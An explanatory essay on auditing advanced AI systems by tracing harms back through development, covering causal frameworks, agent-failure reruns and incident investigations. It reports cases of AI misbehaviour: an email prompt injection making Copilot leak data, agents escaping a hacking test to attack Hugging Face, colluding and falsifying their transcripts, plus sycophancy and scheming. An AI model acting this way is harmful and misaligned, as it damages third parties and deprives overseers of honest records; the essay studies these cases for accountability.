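# Auditing advanced AI systems by tracing their effects back through development

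## What an audit traces, and the links it follows

AI auditing means examining AI systems, and the companies that build them, to reach a conclusion that other people can rely on, such as that a chatbot will not help anyone make a weapon. It resembles financial auditing, in which an accountant examines a firm's records and signs an opinion on them, but an AI system leaves a different sort of record. People decided to build it, bought computing power, gathered data, trained a network, put software around it and opened it to users. What the system does in the world depends on all of these steps, so one way to audit it is to start from its effects and trace them back through its development.

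The best-known statement of this approach is *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, which Apollo Research published in November 2023. Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and deception.

In the narrow sense used in software engineering, an audit is "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, plans or specifications. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes this definition from a standard of the IEEE, an engineers' association. For the newest AI systems, however, there is often nothing to conform to yet. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit more broadly, as any systematic and independent gathering of evidence about a system, an organisation or a process, provided the result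 is reported. Requiring independence is arguably still too strict, since Raji and colleagues designed audits for a company's own staff to carry out. An audit is therefore a structured examination of an AI system or its developer, by insiders or outsiders, that ends in a stated conclusion.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, asking a model two hundred virology questions and scoring the answers is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an auditor uses the score, along with other evidence, to support a conclusion. A good audit yields assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim, such as that the system will not cause a particular harm. The paper proposes a scale of four levels of assurance.

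### Models, systems and how developers make them

An AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts, divides the development of a model into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of these examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding good outputs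 and penalising bad ones. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification. They then combine the model with other software and release the result to their own staff, customers or the public. After release, they monitor its performance and update it.

An AI system combines a model with other software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. Sharkey and colleagues define a system by what shapes its abilities, so they include the model, its standing instructions, the databases it can look things up in, and the prompts that link several models together. In one of their examples, a model has no skill at hacking, but the system may gain that skill if a developer adds the manual for a piece of hacking software to its standing instructions, even though the model's weights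 stay the same. They therefore recommend that auditors reassess a system whenever a developer changes its instructions or databases enough to alter what it can do.

Software around a model can also take abilities away. In June 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, released one set of weights as two systems. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two score broadly alike except where the safeguards trigger, and there Fable 5 scores about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. An auditor who tested only Fable 5 would therefore know little about what Mythos 5 can do in the areas that prompted the safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, notes that one model can underpin many systems with different risks, and that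 the EU AI Act regulates models and systems through distinct mechanisms.

### The links, and which audit examines them

Working back from an effect on the world, Sharkey and colleagues pass through ten links:

1. **Behaviour:** what the system actually outputs or does, together with the context, such as the prompt that set it off.
2. **Affordances:** the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the system has, such as internet access.
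3. **Capabilities and propensities:** what the system could do (the authors separate three kinds of capability, according to the affordances each assumes) and which of those things it tends to do.
4. **Mechanistic structure:** the algorithms that the trained network carries out internally.
5. **Learning:** the process that gives the system this structure, including what it picks up from a prompt.
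6. **Effective compute and training data:** the computation that goes into training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the content of the data.
7. **Security:** protection against theft, intrusion and misuse, with plans for responding to incidents.
8. **Deployment design:** decisions about who gets access, when, and to which functions.
9. **Training design:** decisions about how to train, from the choice of data to the tests along the way.
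10. **Governance:** the institutions, rules and incentives under which people take all these decisions.

The "chain" actually has two branches. In one, training design determines the compute and data used for learning, which produces the internal structure that gives rise to the system's capabilities and propensities. In the other, deployment design and security determine the system's affordances. Both branches shape behaviour, and a harmful act depends on both. A model in cold storage, for example, cannot chat with anyone, whatever it has learned. Governance influences both branches, and the branches can also influence each other. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal, which it uses to persuade researchers to give it internet access.

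The framework has five kinds of audit. A companion piece, Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, spells out what each is for.

| Kind of audit | Links it examines | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| System evaluations | Behaviour; capabilities and propensities; mechanistic structure; learning | Tests what the system does and could do, during and after training, and studies its internal workings |
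| Security audits | Security; affordances the system might gain unintentionally | Reviews defences, attacks them to find weak points, checks incident plans |
| Deployment audits | Deployment design; affordances the developer means to grant | Assesses the risk of giving particular people, or the system itself, particular kinds of access |
| Training design audits | Training design; effective compute and training data; affordances during training | Assesses a training run before it starts, checks the data and any limits on compute |
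| Governance audits | Governance | Maps who is responsible for what, and whether incentives favour safety |

Affordances appear in three of the rows, which fits their importance in the paper. One of its main recommendations is that any proposal to widen a system's affordances should be audited, whether the proposal is for a public release or just a new tool.

Apollo Research has since shifted its emphasis to earlier stages of development. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), it argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It argues that outsiders should also examine intermediate versions of the model, the reward signals that shaped it, and how the developer responded to warning signs along the way.

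### Looking ahead and looking back

Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to use the framework to find sources of risk before any damage occurs, so an auditor who uses the chain this way starts from a hypothetical harm. For example, the harm might be a chatbot explaining how to make an illicit drug. The auditor can test whether the chatbot will do so, with and without a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get round a model's refusals), and then trace the chain back to the training data and check it for recipes. Removing the recipes makes the behaviour harder to produce, but Sharkey and colleagues concede that this gives no strong guarantee, because a model may work out the recipe from what it knows of similar, harmless compounds.

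An investigator can follow the same links after the chatbot has given somebody the recipe, this time to explain one known behaviour. The investigator would check whether an input filter failed, whether someone had changed the standing instructions, whether a late round of fine-tuning had weakened the refusals, and whether anyone saw test results that should have stopped the release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests one such inquiry, an outside audit of the decision to deploy, for cases in which the deployment was recognisably unsafe in retrospect. The Apollo framework has much less on this use of the chain, apart from incident reports and response plans.

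Preventing harm requires anticipating harms that nobody has thought of yet. Explaining a harm after it has happened doesn't, but it depends on what the developer wrote down at the time. Raji and colleagues warn that problems which emerge after deployment can be "difficult or impossible to trace back to their source". They contrast AI with medical devices, whose makers must keep a file documenting every stage of design, and note that AI researchers often struggle to establish where a large dataset came from or what a model's weights mean. Mökander and colleagues propose that auditors create such a record during development.

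A case from image recognition gives some idea of how far outsiders can trace a fault. Researchers found that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved the systems after the findings were published, and Mökander and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem lay in inadequate risk management. That seems plausible, but the inference is indirect. The quick repair suggests that the companies could have fixed the fault earlier, though it doesn't show whether the data, the testing or somebody's decision let the fault through.

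In either direction, the auditor needs something to judge the findings against. A compliance audit compares a system or company with existing rules. A risk assessment is more open-ended and covers what could go wrong, how bad it could be, and whether anyone is controlling it. Sharkey and colleagues regard compliance audits as the ideal where they are possible. In 2023, compliance audits were not possible in many areas because the science of AI safety was young and standards were still emerging, so Sharkey and colleagues also counted risk assessments and tests for dangerous capabilities as auditing. Mökander and colleagues had already reached much the same view, and gave the further reason that language models have too many uses for any one sector's rules to fit.

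Compliance auditors now have more standards to check companies against. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a small number of regulatory regimes have begun to make some risk-management practices legal requirements. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold companies to their own policies as well as to regulations and industry best practice. But a company can fully comply with a policy it wrote itself and still run a serious risk, which is a good reason to keep asking the open question.

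### What the framework inherited and what it left out

The oldest work closely related to the framework is a 2020 paper by Raji and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google. They argued that outside auditors tend to arrive after a product has hurt people, and then see only its outputs. A company's own auditors can follow the product through development and recommend abandoning it before launch. Each stage of Raji and colleagues' procedure produces documents, which together make up an audit report that measures the product against the company's declared principles. But internal audits are less credible to outsiders, who do not see them as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). The framework cites a later work by Raji, Xu and colleagues, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), for the point that AI needs outside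 auditors as well as internal ones.

Sharkey and colleagues name the other two works among those they built on. Mökander and colleagues divided auditing into three layers: governance audits of the company, model audits before release, and application audits of products built on the model. The findings of each layer feed into the others. Shevlane and colleagues concentrated on testing whether the model itself has capabilities sufficient for extreme harm and whether it has a propensity to use them, and they tied the answers to decisions about training, deployment and security.

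Earlier schemes relied heavily on the line between training and deployment, whereas Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo start from a system's effects. They argue that the line matters for risk only because it roughly tracks affordances, since a model that learns by interacting with people or the internet during training can affect the world before it is deployed. They also moved the focus from the model to the system. Some of this had precedent, as Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended testing models both with and without external tools, and testing again before a deployed model gets access to new ones. The clearer gain is in coverage, because laying out everything upstream of an effect in order helps an auditor or regulator notice a link that nobody is examining.

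The framework covers extreme risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems. It excludes smaller-scale harms such as bias, and systems with narrower uses, such as autonomous weapons. Its authors put safety and assurance ahead of cost, political viability and current technical barriers. They present the framework as a set of options, though they believe that all of it could and should be put into practice. Without information on costs, it is hard to choose among the options. Mökander and colleagues had earlier taken the opposite approach, choosing layers that looked feasible and worth their cost. They decided against governance audits of the many scattered firms that build on other companies' models.

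Apollo Research covered part of the missing discussion in its companion piece. It wrote that the case for auditing assumes that audits will not be prohibitively expensive and that regulation will require action when an evaluation finds something alarming. At the time, auditors could only make recommendations, and developers decided whether to follow them.

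## Causes, chains and the case for auditing every link

Each link in the chain stands for a causal claim. For example, the claim that training data shapes what a chatbot can explain means that the same training on different data would have produced a chatbot that can explain different things. Auditors can't settle such a claim with logs and test scores alone, because these record only what happened, and the claim is partly about what would have happened otherwise.

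### What makes something a cause

The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl define causes through interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if reaching in and changing X, while holding fixed everything else that affects Y, would change Y. (The steps through which X acts on Y stay free to move, or X could never have an effect.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show how this differs from correlation. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so a low reading is a good sign that a storm is coming. Pushing the needle down by hand brings no storm. Pearl writes "do" for setting a variable as opposed to observing it:

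P(storm | low reading) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm)

Auditors can easily mistake a correlation for a cause when they study AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. Suppose agents that accidentally delete files have usually received long instructions. The length may cause the deletions, or long instructions may be more common for complicated jobs, in which more can go wrong. To find out, an auditor has to rerun the same job with a shorter instruction.

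Woodward also sets conditions for a clean intervention. It must take complete control of X, must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, must not result from something else that affects Y, and must leave Y's other causes unchanged. A drug trial without a placebo breaks the second condition, since taking any pill may help patients recover. An auditor who clarifies an agent's instruction and moves the agent to a fresh test environment breaks the last condition. If the agent then behaves well, either change could explain it.

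Under this definition, an effect usually has many causes. If an agent deleted a file because it had both a bad habit and permission to delete, removing either would have saved the file, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. Omissions can also be causes, as when a plant dies because a gardener didn't water it, or an agent deletes a file because there was no "are you sure?" prompt.

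A backup cause can make the actual cause look irrelevant. In a standard example, one gunman shoots a victim, and a second would have fired if the first had not. The victim would have died without the first shot, even though that shot caused the death. The remedy is to hold fixed the fact that the second gunman did not fire, and then vary whether the first did. Likewise, if an agent obeyed a malicious line on a web page, and an unread email contained the same line, the auditor should keep the email unread and then remove the line from the page.

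Effects can also cancel each other out. Chemistry textbooks in the training data might make a chatbot better at explaining poisons and also better at recognising requests it should refuse. If the two effects balance, the finished chatbot looks unchanged, but anyone who disables the refusals will find the new knowledge.

Identifying a cause does not assign blame. If the neighbour had watered the plant, it would have lived, so the neighbour's inaction is also a cause, though nobody would hold the neighbour responsible. Blame also depends on duties and on what people knew. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the best accident models go beyond blame and help engineers learn as much as possible about every factor.

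A root cause is an upstream factor whose removal would have prevented this effect and would prevent others like it. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, sorts causes into three levels, which help in finding root causes. The lowest level is the events themselves, such as a release of toxic gas. The next is the conditions that produced the events, such as a badly designed valve. The highest is systemic factors, such as production pressure or careless handling of changes. Events are usually specific to one accident, while systemic factors contribute to many, so root causes tend to be systemic. There is no reason to expect an accident to have only one root cause.

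### Rerunning an agent that deleted a file

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder, and it deletes a file that the user needed. The auditor reads the log and finds an ambiguous instruction, a document containing an odd line that an outsider might have planted as an order to delete, and a delete command. From experience with similar cases, the auditor assigns a probability of 0.5 that the agent misread the instruction, 0.3 that it learned in training to clear away anything that looks unused, and 0.2 that it obeyed the planted line. The log would look much the same under all three explanations, so rereading it, however closely, would not change the probabilities.

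The auditor then replaces the ambiguous instruction with a clear one, leaves everything else in place, including the odd line, and runs the agent again. The agent deletes the file again, which would be surprising only if the ambiguous wording had been the problem. To update the probability of each explanation with Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies its starting probability by the chance of the new result under that explanation, then divides by the sum of these products, here 0.47.

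| Explanation | Before the rerun | Chance of a second deletion | Product | After the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Habit learned in training | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Text planted by an outsider | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The probability that the agent misread the instruction, previously the most likely explanation, has dropped to about 0.11. If the agent had left the file alone, it would have risen to 0.85. Either way, the auditor learns something new, because the log contained no run with a clear instruction.

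The rerun barely separates the other two explanations, though. A second deletion was likely under both, and the odds between them have only moved from 3:2 to 4:3. The obvious next test is to keep the clear instruction and remove the planted line. Suppose a deletion now has probability 0.1, 0.8 and 0.05 under the three explanations, and that the runs are otherwise independent. A third deletion would raise the probability of the habit explanation to 0.93. If the agent spared the file, the planted line would be the most probable explanation, at 0.65.

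In real cases, the explanations may combine, as when a planted line triggers a habit that would otherwise have stayed dormant. Someone also has to estimate the chances in the third column, ideally by running the same model on many similar jobs.

Researchers have begun to build tools for such reruns. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for them in its title. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the common method, which is to delete, replace or neutralise one event in a run, let the agent continue from that point, and compare how well the two runs achieve the goal.

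*CausalFlow* (2026) takes a failed run and uses a language model to propose several small corrections to one step. It then reruns everything after that step and counts the step as responsible if any correction turns failure into success. This test seems too generous, because an agent can succeed on a rerun by luck, and a late correction, such as restoring the file from a backup, can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles luck better, because it resamples a step from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. For steps that matter only in combination, it uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each step adds across the possible combinations. It was validated on synthetic cases with known answers, a sensible start but an easier test than a real incident.

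These tools work inside a single run. They can find the step where the agent went wrong, but if the reason is a habit from training, the auditor still has to find out what in training produced it.

### The argument for auditing every link

The case that Sharkey and colleagues make for looking upstream has roughly this form:

1. What ultimately matters about an AI system is its effects on the world.
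2. Those effects depend on upstream factors: what the system can reach, what it can do, how developers trained it, and who decided all this.
3. Tests of behaviour leave gaps in what an auditor knows about future effects.
4. Evidence about the upstream factors can fill some of the gaps.
5. **Therefore** auditors should examine every link.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a statement about what audits are for, but effects are a noisy measure of how well a developer behaved. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, point out that a lender's losses depend on the economy as well as on its lending model, so a regulator who looks only at losses may punish bad luck. With AI, the greater worry is probably that a regulator who looks only at effects will overlook recklessness, because a reckless release may do no harm the first few times.

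Premise 2 is close to a truism, but effects also depend on things outside the chain, such as how well a hospital has defended its computers against a hacking agent. The links are also not independent. Sharkey and colleagues note that a very capable system is a more attractive target for thieves and may be better at copying itself out of the developer's computers, so greater capability tends to bring affordances that nobody intended. Pearl's method assumes that an investigator can alter one mechanism without disturbing the rest, which developers often can't do. For example, removing hacking manuals from the training data may also make the model worse at finding security flaws in its own code.

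Premise 3 is the best supported. A test can show that a system can do something, but for statistical reasons no number of tests can prove that it cannot. Propensities are even harder to establish, because an auditor has to show how the system behaves across a representative range of settings, and that range is enormous.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. In the most favourable case, an auditor inspects a network's internal structure, finds that it has no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and concludes that it couldn't explain how to make a bioweapon however cleverly somebody asked. When Sharkey and colleagues gave this example in 2023, they described the science needed for such an inspection as in its infancy. The other upstream evidence they discussed was also rough. The amount of computation used in training correlates with general ability but doesn't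 predict when a particular ability will appear, and there was no agreed measure of progress in algorithms.

In a simple chain, complete knowledge of one link makes the earlier ones useless for predicting what follows. An auditor who knew exactly what a network computes would not need its training data to predict its answers. Evidence about earlier links helps with prediction only because nobody has that knowledge, but it would be useful for repair even if someone did. A developer who knows which part of training produced the deletion habit can change that part before training the next model.

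Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises show that *some* upstream evidence is worth having, but auditing every link is justified only if each link offers something the others lack and is worth the cost of auditing. Sharkey and colleagues set costs aside, but they do say that auditing should be proportional to a system's capabilities and affordances. This suggests a weaker reading that withstands the objections better, in which an auditor should consider every link and have a reason for skipping any.

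### Controls, loops and missing theories

Leveson objects that accidents often don't look like chains. Safety engineers have traditionally pictured an accident as a line of failures, each causing the next, and have tried to break the line with barriers. Her counterexample is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react, and gas built up. An automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. Every protective device worked as designed until the reactor burst.

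The reasons went back years. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst was safe with ethylbenzene, but its composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests. The belief that it was safe persisted despite similar incidents at other Shell sites. The operators had written their own restart instructions, though they lacked the necessary experience. Government inspectors mostly checked that the right documents existed.

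Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Operators, software, managers and regulators all act on a picture of the process that feedback keeps up to date. Accidents happen when that picture is wrong or when nobody enforces a necessary limit. A safety team that approves an AI release based on tests of an earlier version is in much the same position as the engineers at Moerdijk.

This refutes less than it first appears to, because Leveson keeps the chain of events and adds to it, and the Apollo framework already includes institutions and incentives along with technical faults. But the framework barely covers feedback. An auditor following Leveson would ask at each link what limit the system must stay within, who enforces it, and how they would find out that it had been crossed.

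Leveson also describes a thorough review that missed something. Before a fertiliser plant opened, an experienced team examined part of it with HAZOP, a standard method that works through possible deviations such as "no flow". The team listed 436 actions but missed a requirement for shutting off a gas valve, and the omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire. This is weak evidence, because it is one case and Leveson developed a rival approach. Still, checking many links clearly doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked how they interact.

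Her doubts about assurance itself are more awkward for auditors. When a complex system is nearly finished, changing it is so expensive that assessors face heavy pressure not to find serious problems. After a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the inquiry found that the people assessing its safety had concentrated on showing that it was safe rather than looking for dangerous features. If that happens with AI, audits of finished models will be the least reliable kind, which is a reason to start auditing earlier in development.

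Another objection is that the chain loops back on itself. Developers use AI models to write code, produce training data and grade answers for the next models, so one model's behaviour affects another's training. Sharkey and colleagues describe a tighter loop in online training, where a system's own outputs become training data.

The usual reply is to give each version of the model its own set of links. This year's model can affect next year's training but not its own past, so the loop becomes a longer chain. This removes the circularity but makes the auditor's job harder, because the source of an unwanted behavior may be a model two generations back that the developer no longer keeps. With online training there may be no clear versions at all, and auditors would have to check the data continually instead of once before training.

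*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) raises a more radical objection. It argues that safety tests work in other industries because a causal theory connects the test with later use. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds because, by the laws of physics, the forces will be smaller. Drug trials rely on theories about which traits, such as body weight, affect a drug's action. No comparable theory explains what a neural network will do with a request that nobody has tried.

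Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. It passes its safety test only because every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help". It then gives bomb-making instructions to a child who asks for them without using that word. The argument counts against premise 4 as well as premise 3, since Stanovsky and colleagues hold that even full disclosure of a model's data and design would not solve the problem.

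Stanovsky and colleagues are right that a passed test means less for a chatbot than for a car, but they go too far in saying that we "cannot be certain about it to any extent". A random sample of real requests can support some confidence without any theory of the model, provided that later requests resemble the sample. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, so the models end up fitted to the test. That is a good reason to use fresh questions, though fresh questions won't help if users start asking for different things.

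Interventions help here too. An auditor who suspects the toy model's shortcut can add "help" to harmless requests and remove it from dangerous ones. If the model then refuses the harmless requests and answers the dangerous ones, the auditor has found a cause of the refusals without needing a general theory of neural networks. However, somebody has to think of the shortcut before an auditor can test for it this way.

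Stanovsky and colleagues would have regulators stop relying on such tests and look at how people use a system. Where a malfunction would be too serious, they would require a human to oversee every decision, however well the model scores. Elsewhere, they would accept a warning label. This approach gives up on most links in the causal chain and relies almost entirely on deployment.

### When to set a rule and when to check it

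Gillis and colleagues, who write mainly about algorithms for lending and hiring, offer a more flexible way to choose. They distinguish the stage a rule governs from the stage at which someone checks compliance. A rule can govern what happens before training (no use of certain data), the trained model before its release (it must pass a stress test), or the results after release. The check can't come before the stage the rule governs, but it can come much later. For example, a regulator might forbid certain training data and check for it only after the model has done harm.

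A stylised example of a lender shows why this matters. A quarter of the time, the lender's training data shows that bad times are certain; otherwise, good times have a two-thirds chance. Risky lending is worth 5 to the regulator in good times and −1 in bad, while conservative lending is worth 2 in both. So the regulator wants risky lending except when the data shows that bad times are coming. The lender always earns more from risky lending. Inspecting the trained model costs the regulator *c*, and the other checks are free.

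| What the regulator does | Average value to the regulator | Average profit to the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Bans risky lending in advance | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavily penalises bad results | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspects the model before release | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Inspects the model only after a bad result | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

The ban and the heavy penalty both deter the lender from risks that the regulator would want it to take. Inspection avoids this by judging the lender on what it knew when it chose the model. Inspecting only after a bad result works as well as inspecting every time, because the threat of inspection is enough to keep the lender honest. The expected cost is a quarter as high, because bad times follow a hopeful forecast only a quarter of the time.

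The example can't show which links matter for advanced AI, but it is a reason not to audit them all equally. Gillis and colleagues find that rules set before training make sense when later inspection is very expensive, or when the regulator is mainly worried about what goes into the model. Checking results may be enough when real use closely resembles the training data and penalties are effective. The case for examining the model itself gets stronger as real use differs more from the training data.

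Waiting for harm before auditing also works only if somebody notices the harm, the developer has kept its records, the penalty is large enough to deter, and society can bear the damage. An agent that deletes files probably meets these conditions, so it may be enough to keep good training records and open them after an incident. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen fails the last condition, so it has to be checked before any harm occurs. If the data is itself dangerous or thieves might steal the model, Gillis and colleagues would check even before training starts.

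## From a harm to the behaviour that caused it

The auditor in the file-deletion example started with one agent, one log and a known deletion. After an actual incident, an investigator may know little beyond the damage. Suppose a company's confidential figures turn up on a stranger's server, and the company uses three AI systems from two suppliers. Before the investigator can trace a behaviour back through development, they have to find out which of the systems acted, if any did, what exactly it did, in what context and on whose instructions.

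*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an AI agent incident into three categories and matches each with the records that could confirm it. The paper borrows its method from fields such as aviation, where investigators look past a pilot's mistake to the working conditions, the supervision and the airline's management.

| Category | What it covers | Records that help to identify it |
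|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback; learning methods; the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions); scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | The system prompt; scaffolding logs; documentation and change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task as the user set it; the tools available; the information that reached the agent | User prompts; web pages and other outside material; each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
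| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | The model's reasoning, responses and actions |

The records in the last row are also relevant to the other two categories. The most informative record is often the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. However, this text doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

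Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in what the agent does, without making a claim about minds. In their example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook a page that already exists, fail to see that a subscription means billing people again next month, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out the error handling. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors produce them, so an investigator who finds one still has to ask what caused it.

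### Records that have to exist beforehand

Most public databases of AI incidents can't be used to trace a harm to the behaviour that caused it, because they draw on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A coarse database would list both as collisions with similar injuries, even though the two faults need different repairs.

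Their proposal separates what an incident report should contain from what a developer should keep in case someone asks for it. The report should name the exact version of the model and system, since one product name can cover many versions, and describe the tools the agent used. It can leave out or redact private material. The developer should keep complete, timestamped inputs and outputs for every component, including filters and other software around the model, and be ready to let investigators rerun the same version under the same conditions.

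Keeping all logs forever would be expensive and bad for privacy. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. An incident discovered after two months might therefore have no log. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer in settings where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

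A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, gives some idea of how much the missing records matter. Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could use public information to identify a factor in each category: the scaffolding let the malicious text through, the text was in an inbox that Copilot could read, and the model followed it. But they couldn't determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as an intrusion and complied anyway, because only Microsoft had the logs that might show which. Those would be different faults and might need different repairs.

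### The model or its surroundings

Once the behaviour is clear, investigators need to find its cause, which may lie in the trained model or in the instructions, tools and information around it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI, someone had modified the system prompt to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Because this cause was outside the model, xAI could remove the instruction without retraining anything. An investigator would next ask who was able to add it and why nobody stopped them.

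A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, one of its models, and users found it absurdly flattering. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which said that changes in training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

In both cases users saw a familiar chatbot start behaving strangely, so they could not have known from the behaviour alone which branch to follow. A change log would narrow the possible causes, and rerunning the system without the suspect line in the prompt could show whether that line was responsible. In Grok's case, the public had only xAI's own account of the cause.

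Ezell and colleagues put the system prompt and the training data in the same category, since the developer chooses both and neither changes between uses. That grouping makes sense for deciding who is responsible. For repair, separating the trained weights from everything else is more useful, because a developer can change a prompt in minutes, while retraining takes longer and can have side effects.

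Anthropic's account of four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests also begins with the environment the models were in. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The mistake explains how the models could reach real systems, but not whether a model with better judgement would have noticed that they were real. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026 and did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. If it had kept these transcripts for only 30 days, the January records would have been gone by then.

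### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Even establishing that the intruder was probably OpenAI's own agents took a while. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable intruder only on 20 July, when it compared evidence with Hugging Face after an alert about unusual activity on its own network.

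OpenAI then invited METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account so far of an AI incident of this kind. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It values that use at about $400,000.

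The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were natural questions for the first step back, from the harm to the behaviour: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid what they were doing, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

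About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. They were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, which included the agents' chains of thought.

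For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30%. For the third visit, it simply searched for any agent that had visited the main message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators could match 99 messages out of 100 to an agent in the set. Parts of many transcripts were still missing, so they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

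I think this check is the most reusable part of the investigation. It worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so the investigators could use each to find gaps in the other. The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts.

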